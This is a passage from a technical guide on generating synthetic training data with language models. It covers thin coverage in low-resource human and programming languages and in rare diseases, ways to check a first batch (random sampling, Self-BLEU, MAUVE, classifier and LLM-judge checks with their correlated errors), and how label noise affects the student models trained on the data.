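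It is not certain why GPT-4o wrote Hausa instead of Kanuri. The published prompt contains two example sentences, both in Hausa. If the researchers kept these examples when they asked for Kanuri, the examples may have led GPT-4o to write Hausa. But they cannot be the whole explanation if every model received the same prompt, because the Claude models mostly wrote Kanuri.

### Six Southeast Asian languages

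Newer models show the same decline. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from the cheaper end of their makers' ranges. The table gives the average results for the simplest prompt, which named only a language, a topic and a length. The languages are in order of how much text is available. The middle column is the share of words missing from a dictionary of the requested language. Native speakers rated fluency from 1 to 5, and the scores here are for sentences of about 15 words.

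| Language | Words not in the dictionary | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 2.8% | 4.95 |
| Vietnamese | 1.5% | 4.74 |
| Javanese | 25.2% | 4.24 |
| Minangkabau | 37.0% | 3.56 |
| Acehnese | 41.3% | 2.85 |
| Hitu | 83.6% | 1.66 |

The dictionaries differ greatly in size, which distorts the middle column. The one for Hitu, a language of Indonesia's Maluku Islands, has only 1,347 entries, so it must lack many real Hitu words. But size does not explain the rise from Indonesian to Javanese, because their dictionaries are similar in size, with about 71,000 and 66,000 entries. The fluency ratings, which do not depend on a dictionary, also fall steadily.

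Some of the Hitu output consisted of refusals, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in English that it had no reliable knowledge of the language. Refusals are the best possible failure for someone building a dataset, because they are easy to find and delete. Adding a few human-written Hitu texts to the prompt lowered the share of words outside the dictionary only to 61%, while word lists lowered it much further.

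Individual models' scores differ widely from these averages. On Acehnese sentences of 15 words, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 4.65, GPT-5.4 Mini 2.77 and Claude Haiku 4.5 1.13. Thin coverage therefore depends on the model as well as the language. If one model writes poor Acehnese, it is worth trying another before giving up.

### Classifiers in eleven languages

A model can write good sentences that still make a poor training set. The study by Pecher and colleagues shows how much accuracy a student model loses when the model writing its training data knows less of the language. Llama-3 70B wrote examples for three tasks: identifying a text's sentiment, its topic, or its intent (what a user wants from a virtual assistant). The low-resource languages were Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh, the medium-resource ones were Hebrew, Indonesian, Swahili and Thai, and the high-resource ones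 were English and German.

A student model fine-tuned on up to 100 synthetic examples did about as well as one fine-tuned on the same number of human-labelled examples. Beyond that, more human-labelled data kept improving the student, but the gains from synthetic data levelled off. At 400 examples, the student trained on synthetic data trailed by up to 10 percentage points in the low- and medium-resource languages, and by up to 5 points in English and German. Pecher and colleagues attribute the gap to the synthetic examples being less varied and less informative.

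These figures probably understate the problem for an engineer with no real data, because the prompt contained ten human-written examples, as in the sarcasm test. The researchers also had Llama-3 check its own output for faults such as text in the wrong language, usually English, and they inspected some of the output by hand.

An earlier comparison, *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), found a similar pattern. The best synthetic data for Welsh trailed human data by 11.53% on average, compared with 3.1% for German and 5.8% for English. English presumably has far more pretraining text than German, so beyond some point, the amount of pretraining text seems to matter less than other features of the datasets.

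But Pecher and colleagues interpret their results more favourably, concluding that large models are more useful as generators than as classifiers. With as few as 50 synthetic examples, students generally outperformed Llama-3 itself. The advantage was greatest in low-resource languages, which the model covers least. There, students fine-tuned on all the synthetic data beat Llama-3 by an average of 13 points, compared with 5 to 6 points in high-resource languages. On intent recognition in low-resource languages, the gain reached 40 points. On sentiment, however, fine-tuned students never overtook Llama-3.

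As with sarcasm, a student trained on synthetic data could beat Llama-3 and still do much worse than one trained on human data. The comparison with Llama-3 was also somewhat uneven, because Llama-3 classified texts with no examples in its prompt, while the synthetic data came from prompts with ten human examples. Some of the students' advantage may come from those examples, although Pecher and colleagues say that the examples alone help less than the synthetic data made from them. The favourable conclusion is more relevant to someone with no labelled data in Welsh, but the 10-point gap matters more to someone who could pay for 400 labels.

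### Programming languages with little public code

New programming languages make a cleaner test, because a computer can check the output and a language's release date limits how much of it a model can have seen. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated three sets of programming exercises into Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages whose first stable versions appeared in 2024. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models. On average, the models solved 79% of the exercises in Python and Java, 62% in five less common languages, and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit.

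The table shows the four models' average scores on the hardest set of exercises and the number of public repositories (code projects) on GitHub in July 2025.

| Language | GitHub repositories | Hard exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 76.8% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 70.8% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.8% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 62.8% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 49.1% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 54.7% |
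| Racket | 22,200 | 36.4% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.5% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% |

When a model writes code in a language it has hardly seen, its failures tend to be syntax errors, which break the language's grammar and stop the program before it runs. In Gleam and MoonBit, syntax errors caused about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's. In the better-known languages they typically caused less than 10%, except in Java, where they caused about 30%.

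On the exercises the models did solve, borrowing from a similar language was often enough. One easy MoonBit exercise is to compute the volume of a cube. It supplies the function's opening line, and the one line left to write looks the same in Java. The models scored up to 20% on such exercises. Slipping into a similar language does no harm when the code is the same in both, so an easy test will overstate how well a generator can write the unfamiliar one.

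Giagnorio and colleagues also have evidence that missing text was the cause. They took a version of Qwen 2.5 Coder that solved none of the hard Gleam exercises and trained it further on about 28 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Gleam code and documentation. It then solved 12%. Next, they added to its parameters the difference between the maker's instruction-following version and the original, which raised the score to 26%. The exercises were the same throughout, so the earlier failures were not caused by impossible tasks or unclear requests. The researchers also used far more text than the 5,000 sentence pairs in the Kanuri experiment, which may help explain why the training worked.

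The models in this study are old, but stronger ones also fail in unfamiliar programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 problems. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as curiosities, the highest score was 11.2%, even though the prompt contained the language's full documentation. Adding three worked examples raised scores by less than one point on average. These languages are difficult by design; one uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and another reads like the script of a play. Scarce training data is therefore only part of the reason for the low scores, and the results for Gleam, which programmers use for ordinary work, are better evidence of its effect.

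Bad syntax in a dataset of programs is easy to detect because a compiler rejects it immediately, but there is no equivalent check for an invented word in a Kanuri sentence.

### Rare diseases

Rare clinical cases seldom appear in public text, because few patients have them and privacy rules keep most of their records out. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, a survey with case studies, present generation as a way to fill this gap, since an engineer can request rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur. But requesting a case does not give the generator any knowledge of the disease. In the approach they describe, the medical facts come from a source such as a patient record or a list of symptoms, and the generator only puts them into words. They warn that prompting alone tends to produce stereotyped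 phrasing. They add that most studies in this field test their models on more synthetic text, so a mistake about a disease could appear in both the training and the test data without lowering any score.

Some results are more encouraging. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025), third-year medical students read synthetic conversations with patients and judged 90% of them to be possible cases of the intended disease. However, the students rejected only 74% of the 73 conversations that the researchers had paired with a wrong disease, so their approval is weaker evidence than the 90% suggests. Being a possible case of a disease is also a lower standard than being a typical one.

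In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), a model trained only on synthetic cases performed about as well as one trained only on real case reports. The medical facts in the synthetic cases came from structured knowledge bases, and the generator had to turn them into realistic accounts.

*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes 34,666 such cases, which the researchers built by combining the recorded signs of each disease from two databases, the Human Phenotype Ontology and Orphanet. They added unrelated symptoms at random, because real patients have those too. Taking the signs from databases avoids much of the thin coverage, since the generator needs to know how a case reads but much less about the disease. The method depends on how well the databases describe the disease, and a list of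 signs may not show which of them occur together.

### Estimating coverage beforehand

The makers of most commercial models do not publish their training text, so an engineer has to estimate indirectly how much of the task a model has seen. The quickest way is to have the model do the task itself, for example by classifying a few dozen real texts. Pecher and colleagues found that Llama-3 scored poorly at recognising intents in low-resource languages, yet its examples trained much better classifiers. An engineer relying on this test would have wrongly rejected the model. A low score can also result from either too little exposure to the task or a weak prompt, which is why the sarcasm and finance sets of Li and colleagues remain hard to interpret.

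A high score can also mislead, since a model may understand a language that it cannot write. Bafna and colleagues' work suggests testing the two abilities separately. Models may also do better on text that sounds less natural to people. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, studied questions that mix English with another language, as many bilingual people do. Native speakers found the questions more natural when they used the other language's grammar, but eleven models scored half a point higher on average when the questions used English grammar.

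Another approach is to count related text in open sources, such as Wikipedia, GitHub or Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A very low count is a useful warning, as it was for Gleam, but otherwise counts are a rough guide. R has nearly twice as many repositories as Lua, but models did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons by Giagnorio and colleagues, perhaps because Lua is more like Python. In Sharma and Chopra's tests, the best score came in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, while Brainfuck, with 2,028, reached only 6.2%. Counts don't reflect the help a model gets from similar languages. They also don't show differences between models, and Gemini and Claude Haiku differed by more than three points out of five on Acehnese. Most human languages can't be assessed this way because, according to Sinanta and colleagues, Wikipedia and Common Crawl contain text in only about 4% of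 the world's languages.

Native speakers or experts can judge the output directly, but a few of them may not be enough. After the first Kanuri ratings, DeRenzi and colleagues had ten native-speaking linguists rate the same 400 sentences, 100 from each of four models. Seven ranked GPT-4o last, with average scores of 1.4 or lower. The other three ranked it first, and two of them gave it 6.6 or more. Those three had apparently rated the quality of the sentences without considering whether they were in Kanuri. With only two raters, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's average spanned 5.86 points on a scale with a range of six. Asking raters to name the language before scoring the text would probably have caught the error.

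Experts disagree about professional text too. For *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026), two neurologists read the same 60 letters, some real and some synthetic. Both recognised every real letter as a doctor's work, but one judged 56.7% of the synthetic letters to be at least doctor-like and the other 86.7%. Raters can also mark down correct text. The Javanese dictionary used by Sinanta and colleagues mostly records the Yogyakarta variety, and their annotator, who speaks another dialect, found some of its words unfamiliar. People who score sentences one at a time also won't notice when two-thirds of a corpus is repetition, as it was in Chichewa.

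Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but Sinanta and colleagues found that it fails for languages whose native readers are hardest to find. They compared fluency scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash with those of native speakers. For Indonesian, the model's scores were almost the same on average. For Hitu, they were 1.19 points too high on the five-point scale and had little relation to which texts the native speakers preferred.

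## Inspecting a first batch before generating more

An engineer can only roughly estimate in advance what a generator knows, so it is worth checking a few hundred of its examples before paying for a hundred thousand. Reading a sample requires only a person who understands the task, but most other checks also require some real texts, often with labels.

### Reading a random sample

The first few dozen examples will show whether the format is right, because a broken format usually affects most of a batch. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a pilot of 25 course reviews, meant to check that every step of the process worked before the full run. A sample that small can easily miss a rarer fault. If 5% of the labels are wrong, there is a 28% chance that 25 random examples will include none of the wrong ones.

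Estimating the share of faulty examples takes a larger sample, drawn at random from the whole batch. Suppose a reader finds 20 wrong labels in 100 examples. The estimated share p is 0.2, and the 95% margin of error for a sample of n is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.08

The true share is therefore probably between 12% and 28%. Reading 400 examples would halve the margin to 4 points, because the margin shrinks with the square root of n. The formula fails when the reader finds no faults, since it then gives a margin of zero. The useful figure then is the highest fault rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time. For 100 examples, solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 3%. So even if a sample of 100 is clean, a final set of 100,000 could contain about 3,000 faulty examples.

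A low overall fault rate can also hide a label with many faults. In Bexte and Zesch's generated student answers, most of those labelled irrelevant were irrelevant, but only a third of those labelled partially correct were. A sample of 100 spread evenly over five labels has 20 answers for each, and at a fault rate of 20% the margin of error for each label is about 18 percentage points. It is better to decide how many examples to read per label, and to read more for labels that are hard to tell apart.

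The margin accounts only for chance in which texts were drawn, not for mistakes by the reader. Readers should label each text without seeing the label the generator was given, as Bexte and Zesch's graders did, because a reader who knows that a review is meant to be positive may look for reasons to agree. Having a second person label some of the same texts shows how much the result depends on the reader.

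### Checking labels with a classifier

An engineer with enough real labelled data can train a classifier on that data and run the classifier over the whole batch. Label correctness is the share of examples where the classifier's prediction matches the requested label. This is much faster than reading thousands of texts, but the classifier also makes mistakes.

Its mistakes can be allowed for. Let a be the share of correctly labelled examples that the classifier accepts, b the share of wrongly labelled ones that it accepts, and c the true label correctness. The classifier will accept a·c + b·(1 − c) of the batch. To take invented numbers, if a is 0.9, b is 0.2 and c is 0.8, it accepts 76%. Turning the formula round recovers the true figure:

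c = (share accepted − b)/(a − b) = (0.76 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.8

The hand-labelled sample gives estimates of a and b. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the same two error rates in its estimates when the checker is a language model, and lets them vary between parts of the output. It reports that most existing pipelines either treat the checker's verdicts as true or apply rough corrections.

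### Measuring diversity

Repetition is easy to miss when reading examples one at a time, so it has to be measured across the whole batch. The usual measure is Self-BLEU, which *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced to detect generators that had collapsed into producing a few similar sentences. BLEU scores a text from 0 to 1 by how many of its short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each generated text this way, with all the others as references, and averages the results. A higher score means less diversity.

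*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts. A set of 200,000 would take about 40 billion. Ye and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 texts at random and compared each with the other 999. Scores are comparable only between samples of the same size, because a text is more likely to share a phrase with 999 others than with 99.

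Self-BLEU also measures only wording. Two reviews that make the same complaint in different words count as diverse, and random strings of words would score as extremely diverse. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) mentions research that found it weak at detecting collapse, the problem it was meant to reveal. Also counting near-duplicates helps because an average can hide a cluster of them. When Lago and colleagues removed near-duplicates, including copies of text from the human dataset, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed. Some of that excess came from using cautious sampling settings for part-of-speech tagging and parsing.

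### More variety, fewer correct labels

The easiest way to get more variety is to sample less probable words, but this also makes the text more likely to stray from its label. Ye and colleagues measured both effects in ZeroGen by comparing three ways of choosing the next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, top-k sampling draws from the k most probable, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. They measured correctness with RoBERTa-Large, which they had trained on the real data for each task. The student model was DistilBERT, and its score on SQuAD is the percentage of answers it got exactly right.

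| Source of the text | IMDb Self-BLEU | IMDb correctness | IMDb student | SQuAD Self-BLEU | SQuAD correctness | SQuAD student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.92 | 99.67 | 74.40 | 0.55 | 31.07 | 24.19 |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 0.59 | 94.46 | 79.50 | 0.29 | 18.74 | 25.68 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.25 | 84.91 | 83.70 | 0.17 | 14.57 | 24.70 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.15 | 82.53 | 83.40 | 0.16 | 13.30 | 23.93 |
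| People | 0.30 | 92.42 | 87.24 | 0.14 | 95.37 | 76.28 |

On IMDb, greedy decoding produced almost perfect labels but the least accurate student, because the reviews were so similar that the student had little to learn from. They were not all identical, probably because each prompt named a different film. Nucleus sampling lowered label correctness from 99.67% to 82.53% but raised the student's accuracy by 9 points. So the dataset with the most correct labels is not necessarily the best, although how much error a student can tolerate depends on the kind of error.

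The last row shows why these measures need a human baseline. The classifier agreed with only 92.42% of the labels on real reviews, so a score of 99.67% suggests that the generated reviews are unusually obvious. Reviews generated with nucleus sampling had a lower Self-BLEU than the real ones, and some of that extra variety may come from text that strays off the subject.

Four experts also rated 100 reviews from each source except top-k with k = 5. They judged 72% of the reviews from top-k sampling with k = 40 to be correct, well below the classifier's 84.91%. The experts also required the text to be relevant to films, whereas a two-way classifier labels any text positive or negative, even if it is off topic. The experts rated nucleus sampling higher, at 81%, while top-k scored slightly higher with the classifier. With 100 reviews each, the experts' 9-point difference has a margin of error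 of about 12 points, so their ranking may be due to chance.

On SQuAD, correctness started at 31.07% and fell to 13.30%. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the generator has to satisfy several conditions at once. A SQuAD question has to make sense for the passage and have the chosen answer, whereas a film review only has to suit its label. If a generator met each of three independent conditions 90% of the time, it would meet all three only 73% of the time (0.9³).

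But the two columns of correctness figures aren't directly comparable, because a random label on IMDb is right half the time, while a random phrase from a Wikipedia passage is almost never the right answer to a question. QNLI is a fairer comparison with IMDb because it also has two labels but involves a passage and a question. Correctness on QNLI was 83.18% with greedy decoding and 63.37% with nucleus sampling. Both figures are well below those for IMDb, which supports the explanation.

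### Comparing the batch with real text

A batch can be varied and correctly labelled but still unlike any text the student model will be used on. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a score for how close a set of generated texts is to a set of human ones. The MAUVE score runs from just above 0 to 1, and equals 1 only if the two distributions are the same. It falls if the generator writes texts that people would not, or fails to write texts that people would.

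To calculate it, a language model first turns each real or generated text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. An algorithm then uses these lists to group the texts into clusters. The shares of real texts in each cluster form a distribution P, and the shares of generated texts form a distribution Q. If 8% of real reviews but only 1% of generated ones fall into a cluster of complaints about sound quality, the generator produces too few reviews on that subject.

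The score compares P and Q using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they differ. KL becomes infinite if one distribution gives no weight to a cluster that the other uses, so Pillutla and colleagues compare each with a mixture of the two:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

KL(Q‖R) measures the unlikely text and KL(P‖R) measures the missing text. Each divergence is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and varying λ then traces a curve of the trade-off between them. MAUVE is the area under that curve. Pillutla and colleagues generated 5,000 texts for each experiment, so a score from a first batch of a few hundred should be treated as rough.

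MAUVE does not take labels into account, so swapping every label in a batch of film reviews would leave the score unchanged unless the engineer calculated it separately for each label. A medical report with the wrong symptoms may also be assigned to the same cluster as a correct one.

A simpler test is to train a classifier to tell real texts from synthetic ones. Nadăs and colleagues describe this as a measure of realism, since a classifier that does no better than guessing has found no difference between the two sets. If the classifier succeeds, the next step is to find out which differences it uses, because they may be trivial. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, found that synthetic questions about a passage were longer than human ones and copied more of its wording. The copying could harm a student model because it makes answers easier to find. But the synthetic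 questions may be better in another respect, because they drew on more parts of the passage, while people tended to ask about the beginning.

### Testing a student on real data

The most direct check is to train a student model on the batch and test it on real labelled examples used in neither the prompts nor the training. With 200 examples, the margin of error is about 5.5 points at an accuracy of 80%, which is enough to detect a serious failure. Lago and colleagues ran this test on synthetic sets from four open generators. The table compares the best of the four with a human-labelled set of the same size. Each row has its own measure, with 100 as a perfect score.

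| Task | Best synthetic set | Human-labelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment on a five-level scale | 43.0 | 58.1 |
| Emotions in tweets | 40.8 | 59.0 |
| Parts of speech | 82.2 | 93.0 |
| Dependency trees | 24.9 | 93.2 |

Many of the dependency trees were invalid, so anyone who had inspected them would have expected the poor result. The sentiment examples were well formed, and someone skimming them could easily have approved the set, even though the student model trained on it ended up 15 points behind.

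Nadăs and colleagues note that a low score doesn't show what caused it. The other measures can help identify the cause. For ZeroGen's greedy reviews, near-perfect correctness and a Self-BLEU of 0.92 suggest that the problem is a lack of variety.

The comparison also slightly favours human data because, as Ashok and May acknowledge, their human training and test examples came from the same source. A student model trained on those examples can learn patterns specific to that source along with the task, as with the sarcasm headlines from The Onion. To find out whether a student will work elsewhere, an engineer needs test data from where it will be used.

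### Checks that share the generator's faults

ZeroGen uses a synthetic validation set to choose between versions of the student, and ProGen uses one to choose which examples to reuse. Such a set can also reveal scattered errors. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, no student can predict which ones, so no student will score much above 90%.

A synthetic test set cannot catch mistakes that the student model has learned from the generator. If the generator labels every sarcastic compliment as sincere praise, the student could score 100% on the synthetic set and still misclassify every real sarcastic review.

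Synthetic tests also tend to be easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading tests, one on negation and one on quantities. The questions were often valid under the original guidelines, but they were easier for models than the human-written ones. Lago and colleagues found that most of the synthetic sentiment and emotion sets they examined were easier for a student model to learn than the human sets.

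Another common shortcut is to have a second language model judge the batch. Whether this works depends on which mistakes the judge makes as well as how many. Imagine 100 examples with 20 wrong labels and a judge that is right 90% of the time. If its ten mistakes are spread evenly, it accepts two of the wrong labels and rejects eight of the right ones. If all ten fall on wrong labels, it accepts those ten along with all 80 right ones, so the batch appears to be 90% correct when it is 80% correct.

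Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a task with only two labels, two models that are both wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong label. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company as the grader.

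A judge can also favour its own style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a judge may be related to a generator: they are the same model, one was trained from the other or on its output, or both belong to the same family. The researchers trained students on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, then had these models judge the students against one another. For two Mistral-7B students, one trained on answers from GPT-4o and the other on answers from Gemini, a student's win rate from its own generator was on average 23.6% higher than the mean of its win rates from the two judges. The difference was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The bias therefore varies between pairs of models, and an engineer would need an outside check to find out whether it affects theirs.

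Choosing a judge from another company does not solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges made mistakes on the same examples when choosing the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, and the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors was 0.206. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

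n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together gave only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so combining those two kinds adds more independent evidence than combining leading models from different companies. Mixed panels aren't always more accurate, though. The majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports shared errors between language models and decision models, a different kind of automatic grader.

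The risk is greatest where coverage is thin, because all the models may lack the same information. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four language models were asked 3,000 questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. A panel that required unanimous agreement would have approved all 172 wrong answers. In specialist fields, a model judge's grades may also bear little relation to an expert's. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that automatic grades on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

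Giving the judge a reference answer helps, because judges without one tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). But a judge that relies only on references marks down correct answers that the references omit, and averaging the scores of several such judges doesn't correct this error.

### When strong and weak models disagree

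Models can still help to find suspicious examples, even if their approval is weak evidence. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, tested a way of doing this on about 310,000 synthetic programming requests with answers. They measured how much easier it becomes for a model to predict the request Q once it has seen the answer A:

RMI = log PPL(Q) − log PPL(Q | A)

PPL is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, and RMI is reverse mutual information. If giving the model the answer lowers the perplexity of the request from 20 to 5, RMI is log 4, or about 1.4.

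A low RMI suggests that the answer has little to do with the request. In one example, with an RMI of −0.13, the request was just "Hi!" and the answer began with the stray word "compensated" before offering help with Python. A very high RMI can also be a bad sign. In another example, with an RMI of 3.37, the request asked how to convert "a gritty sulla matrix", which means nothing, and the answer repeated the invented terms above some generic code. Both texts were fluent and closely matched, so a judge that was asked only whether the answer suited the request could well have approved it.

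Lei and colleagues ranked the examples by RMI among requests of similar perplexity, then trained the same student on different quarters of the data. On HumanEval+, a set of programming exercises, the student solved 67.68% after training on the lowest-scoring quarter, 70.12% on the highest, 72.56% on the quarter just above the middle and 69.51% on a random quarter. They conclude that both extremes are harmful. The evidence is good for the lowest quarter, which led to worse results than a random one on all four of their tests. The highest quarter led to about the same results as a random one, so it probably contains many sound examples as well as echoes.

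Lei and colleagues also compared scores from a stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. The two rankings correlated at about 0.7. An example that both models rate highly may be an echo, which even a weak model can spot, and one that both rate poorly may be corrupt, trivial or too hard. They therefore kept examples that ranked higher with the strong model than with the weak one, reasoning that these were valid and that a model could still learn from them.

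| Quarter of the data kept | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's rank higher | 71.95 | 58.73 |
| Both ranks high | 68.90 | 59.52 |
| Both ranks low | 65.85 | 55.56 |
| Weak model's rank higher | 67.07 | 62.43 |
| All the data | 72.56 | 59.52 |

The results only partly fit this reasoning. Examples that the weak model ranked higher, which the method discards as too easy, gave the best score on MBPP+, another set of exercises. The method also worked when Lei and colleagues replaced the "weak" model with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is the better of the two at programming. They infer that meaningful disagreement matters more than a gap in ability. Each result comes from a single training run, and the 3-point advantage over examples that both models ranked highly is a difference of five exercises out of 164.

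The safest use of such scores on a first batch is to choose which examples to read. An engineer who sorts the examples by RMI and reads some from each end will find echoes and mismatches faster than by reading at random. These examples aren't a random sample, so the engineer should leave them out of the estimate of the overall fault rate. RMI also doesn't measure whether the code works, since a request can be as easy to guess from a wrong program as from a right one.

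### Telling a weak prompt from thin coverage

None of these measures shows whether a bad batch resulted from a weak prompt or from gaps in the generator's knowledge. An engineer can investigate by changing the generator's input and seeing which change helps. The following test is based on reasoning and is not an established standard.

1. Generate one batch from the description of the task alone.
2. Generate another from the same description with a few real labelled examples as demonstrations.
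3. Generate a third from the description with reference material about the subject, such as a word list, a textbook passage or a list of symptoms, but no labelled examples.
4. Mix the three batches together and have people label a random sample from each without knowing which batch a text came from.

The generator, the sampling settings and the number of examples per label should stay the same throughout. Demonstrations should help most when the prompt is weak, because they mainly show where the boundaries between labels lie. Reference material supplies facts or vocabulary, so it should help most when the model knows little about the task. The table gives invented results for four tasks. Each figure is the share of correct examples in a sample of 400 from one batch.

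| Invented task | Description only | With demonstrations | With reference material | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting emails by a firm's own categories | 62% | 88% | 65% | Weak prompt |
| Writing case notes for rare diseases | 62% | 66% | 87% | Thin coverage |
| Grading answers on an obscure branch of law | 62% | 75% | 76% | Both |
| Guessing which jokes an audience preferred | 62% | 63% | 64% | Unclear |

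With samples of 400, the margin of error on the difference between two batches is about 6 or 7 percentage points. The rise from 62% to 88% for the emails is well outside that margin, but the rise from 62% to 66% for the case notes could be chance. Samples of 100 would double the margin, which would still be small enough to detect a gain of 25 points.

Experiments described earlier included parts of this test. For their financial news task, Li, Zhu and colleagues generated the first two batches but none with reference material. Sinanta and colleagues tried both additions for Hitu, and word lists helped more than human-written texts, as one would expect when coverage is thin.

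The main weakness of this test is that the two additions can overlap. A real case note used as a demonstration also contains medical facts, and a textbook passage may explain a distinction that the prompt left out. The demonstrations should therefore cover subjects the generator probably knows, and the reference material should leave out any rules for assigning labels. A teacher's model answer is hard to assign to either category because it supplies both the facts and the standard for a complete answer.

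It also helps to check each batch's diversity and to test a student model trained on it on real data, since demonstrations in the prompt can make the examples more correct but less varied. How easily a student learns the examples is a poor substitute for these checks. Lago and colleagues found that adding real examples to their prompts had no consistent effect on that measure.

If both additions help, a fourth batch with both will show whether the gains add together. If neither helps, the engineer should try different demonstrations and another generator before giving up. The people checking the batch may also disagree about the right labels, and then no prompt or reference book will raise the score much.

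## What faulty examples do to the model trained on them

A student model trained on data with 20% wrong labels may learn the task almost perfectly or fail on every input of a certain kind, depending on which examples are mislabeled. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from one text to the next, from systematic error, which recurs predictably, for example on certain topics or styles of writing.

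### Errors scattered at random

Suppose a task has two labels, positive and negative, and p is the probability that the right label for a given text is positive. Some process then flips each label with probability η, whatever the text. The training set will show "positive" if the right label was positive and did not flip, or was negative and did. The probability of this is

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = (1 − 2η)p + η

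Subtracting one half shows where the observed probability crosses it:

(1 − 2η)p + η − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

When η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so the observed probability is above one half exactly when p is. A student that learned the observed probabilities perfectly would choose the right label for every text, even with 40% of the labels wrong. When η is one half, the labels carry no information, and when it is higher, the student learns the opposite of the task.

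With k labels and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the limit rises to (k − 1)/k, because the right label is the most common until then. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) came close to this limit in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, where they randomly replaced 70% of the labels on news articles sorted into four topics. This left the right label on 30% of the articles and each wrong one on about 23%, but BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10%.

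The derivation assumes unlimited data, and real students do worse. Random flips multiply the distance between p and one half by 1 − 2η, so an example that is certain to be positive appears to have a probability of 0.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.6 at 40%. The number of examples needed to distinguish p from one half grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times at 40%. A student that trains for too long can also memorise individual wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measured the effect of wrong labels on three students that classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews.

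| Student | Original labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.33 | 90.72 | 88.82 | 75.51 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.41 | 90.71 | 81.62 | 57.72 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.12 | 91.62 | 95.12 | 85.13 |

Llama-2 is very unlikely to have benefited from having 30% of its training labels wrong, so some of these differences must be due to chance. Still, all three student models lost a lot of accuracy when 40% of the labels were wrong, well below the theoretical limit. Adding typos to the reviews while keeping the labels the same changed accuracy by less than half a point.

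### Errors on one kind of input

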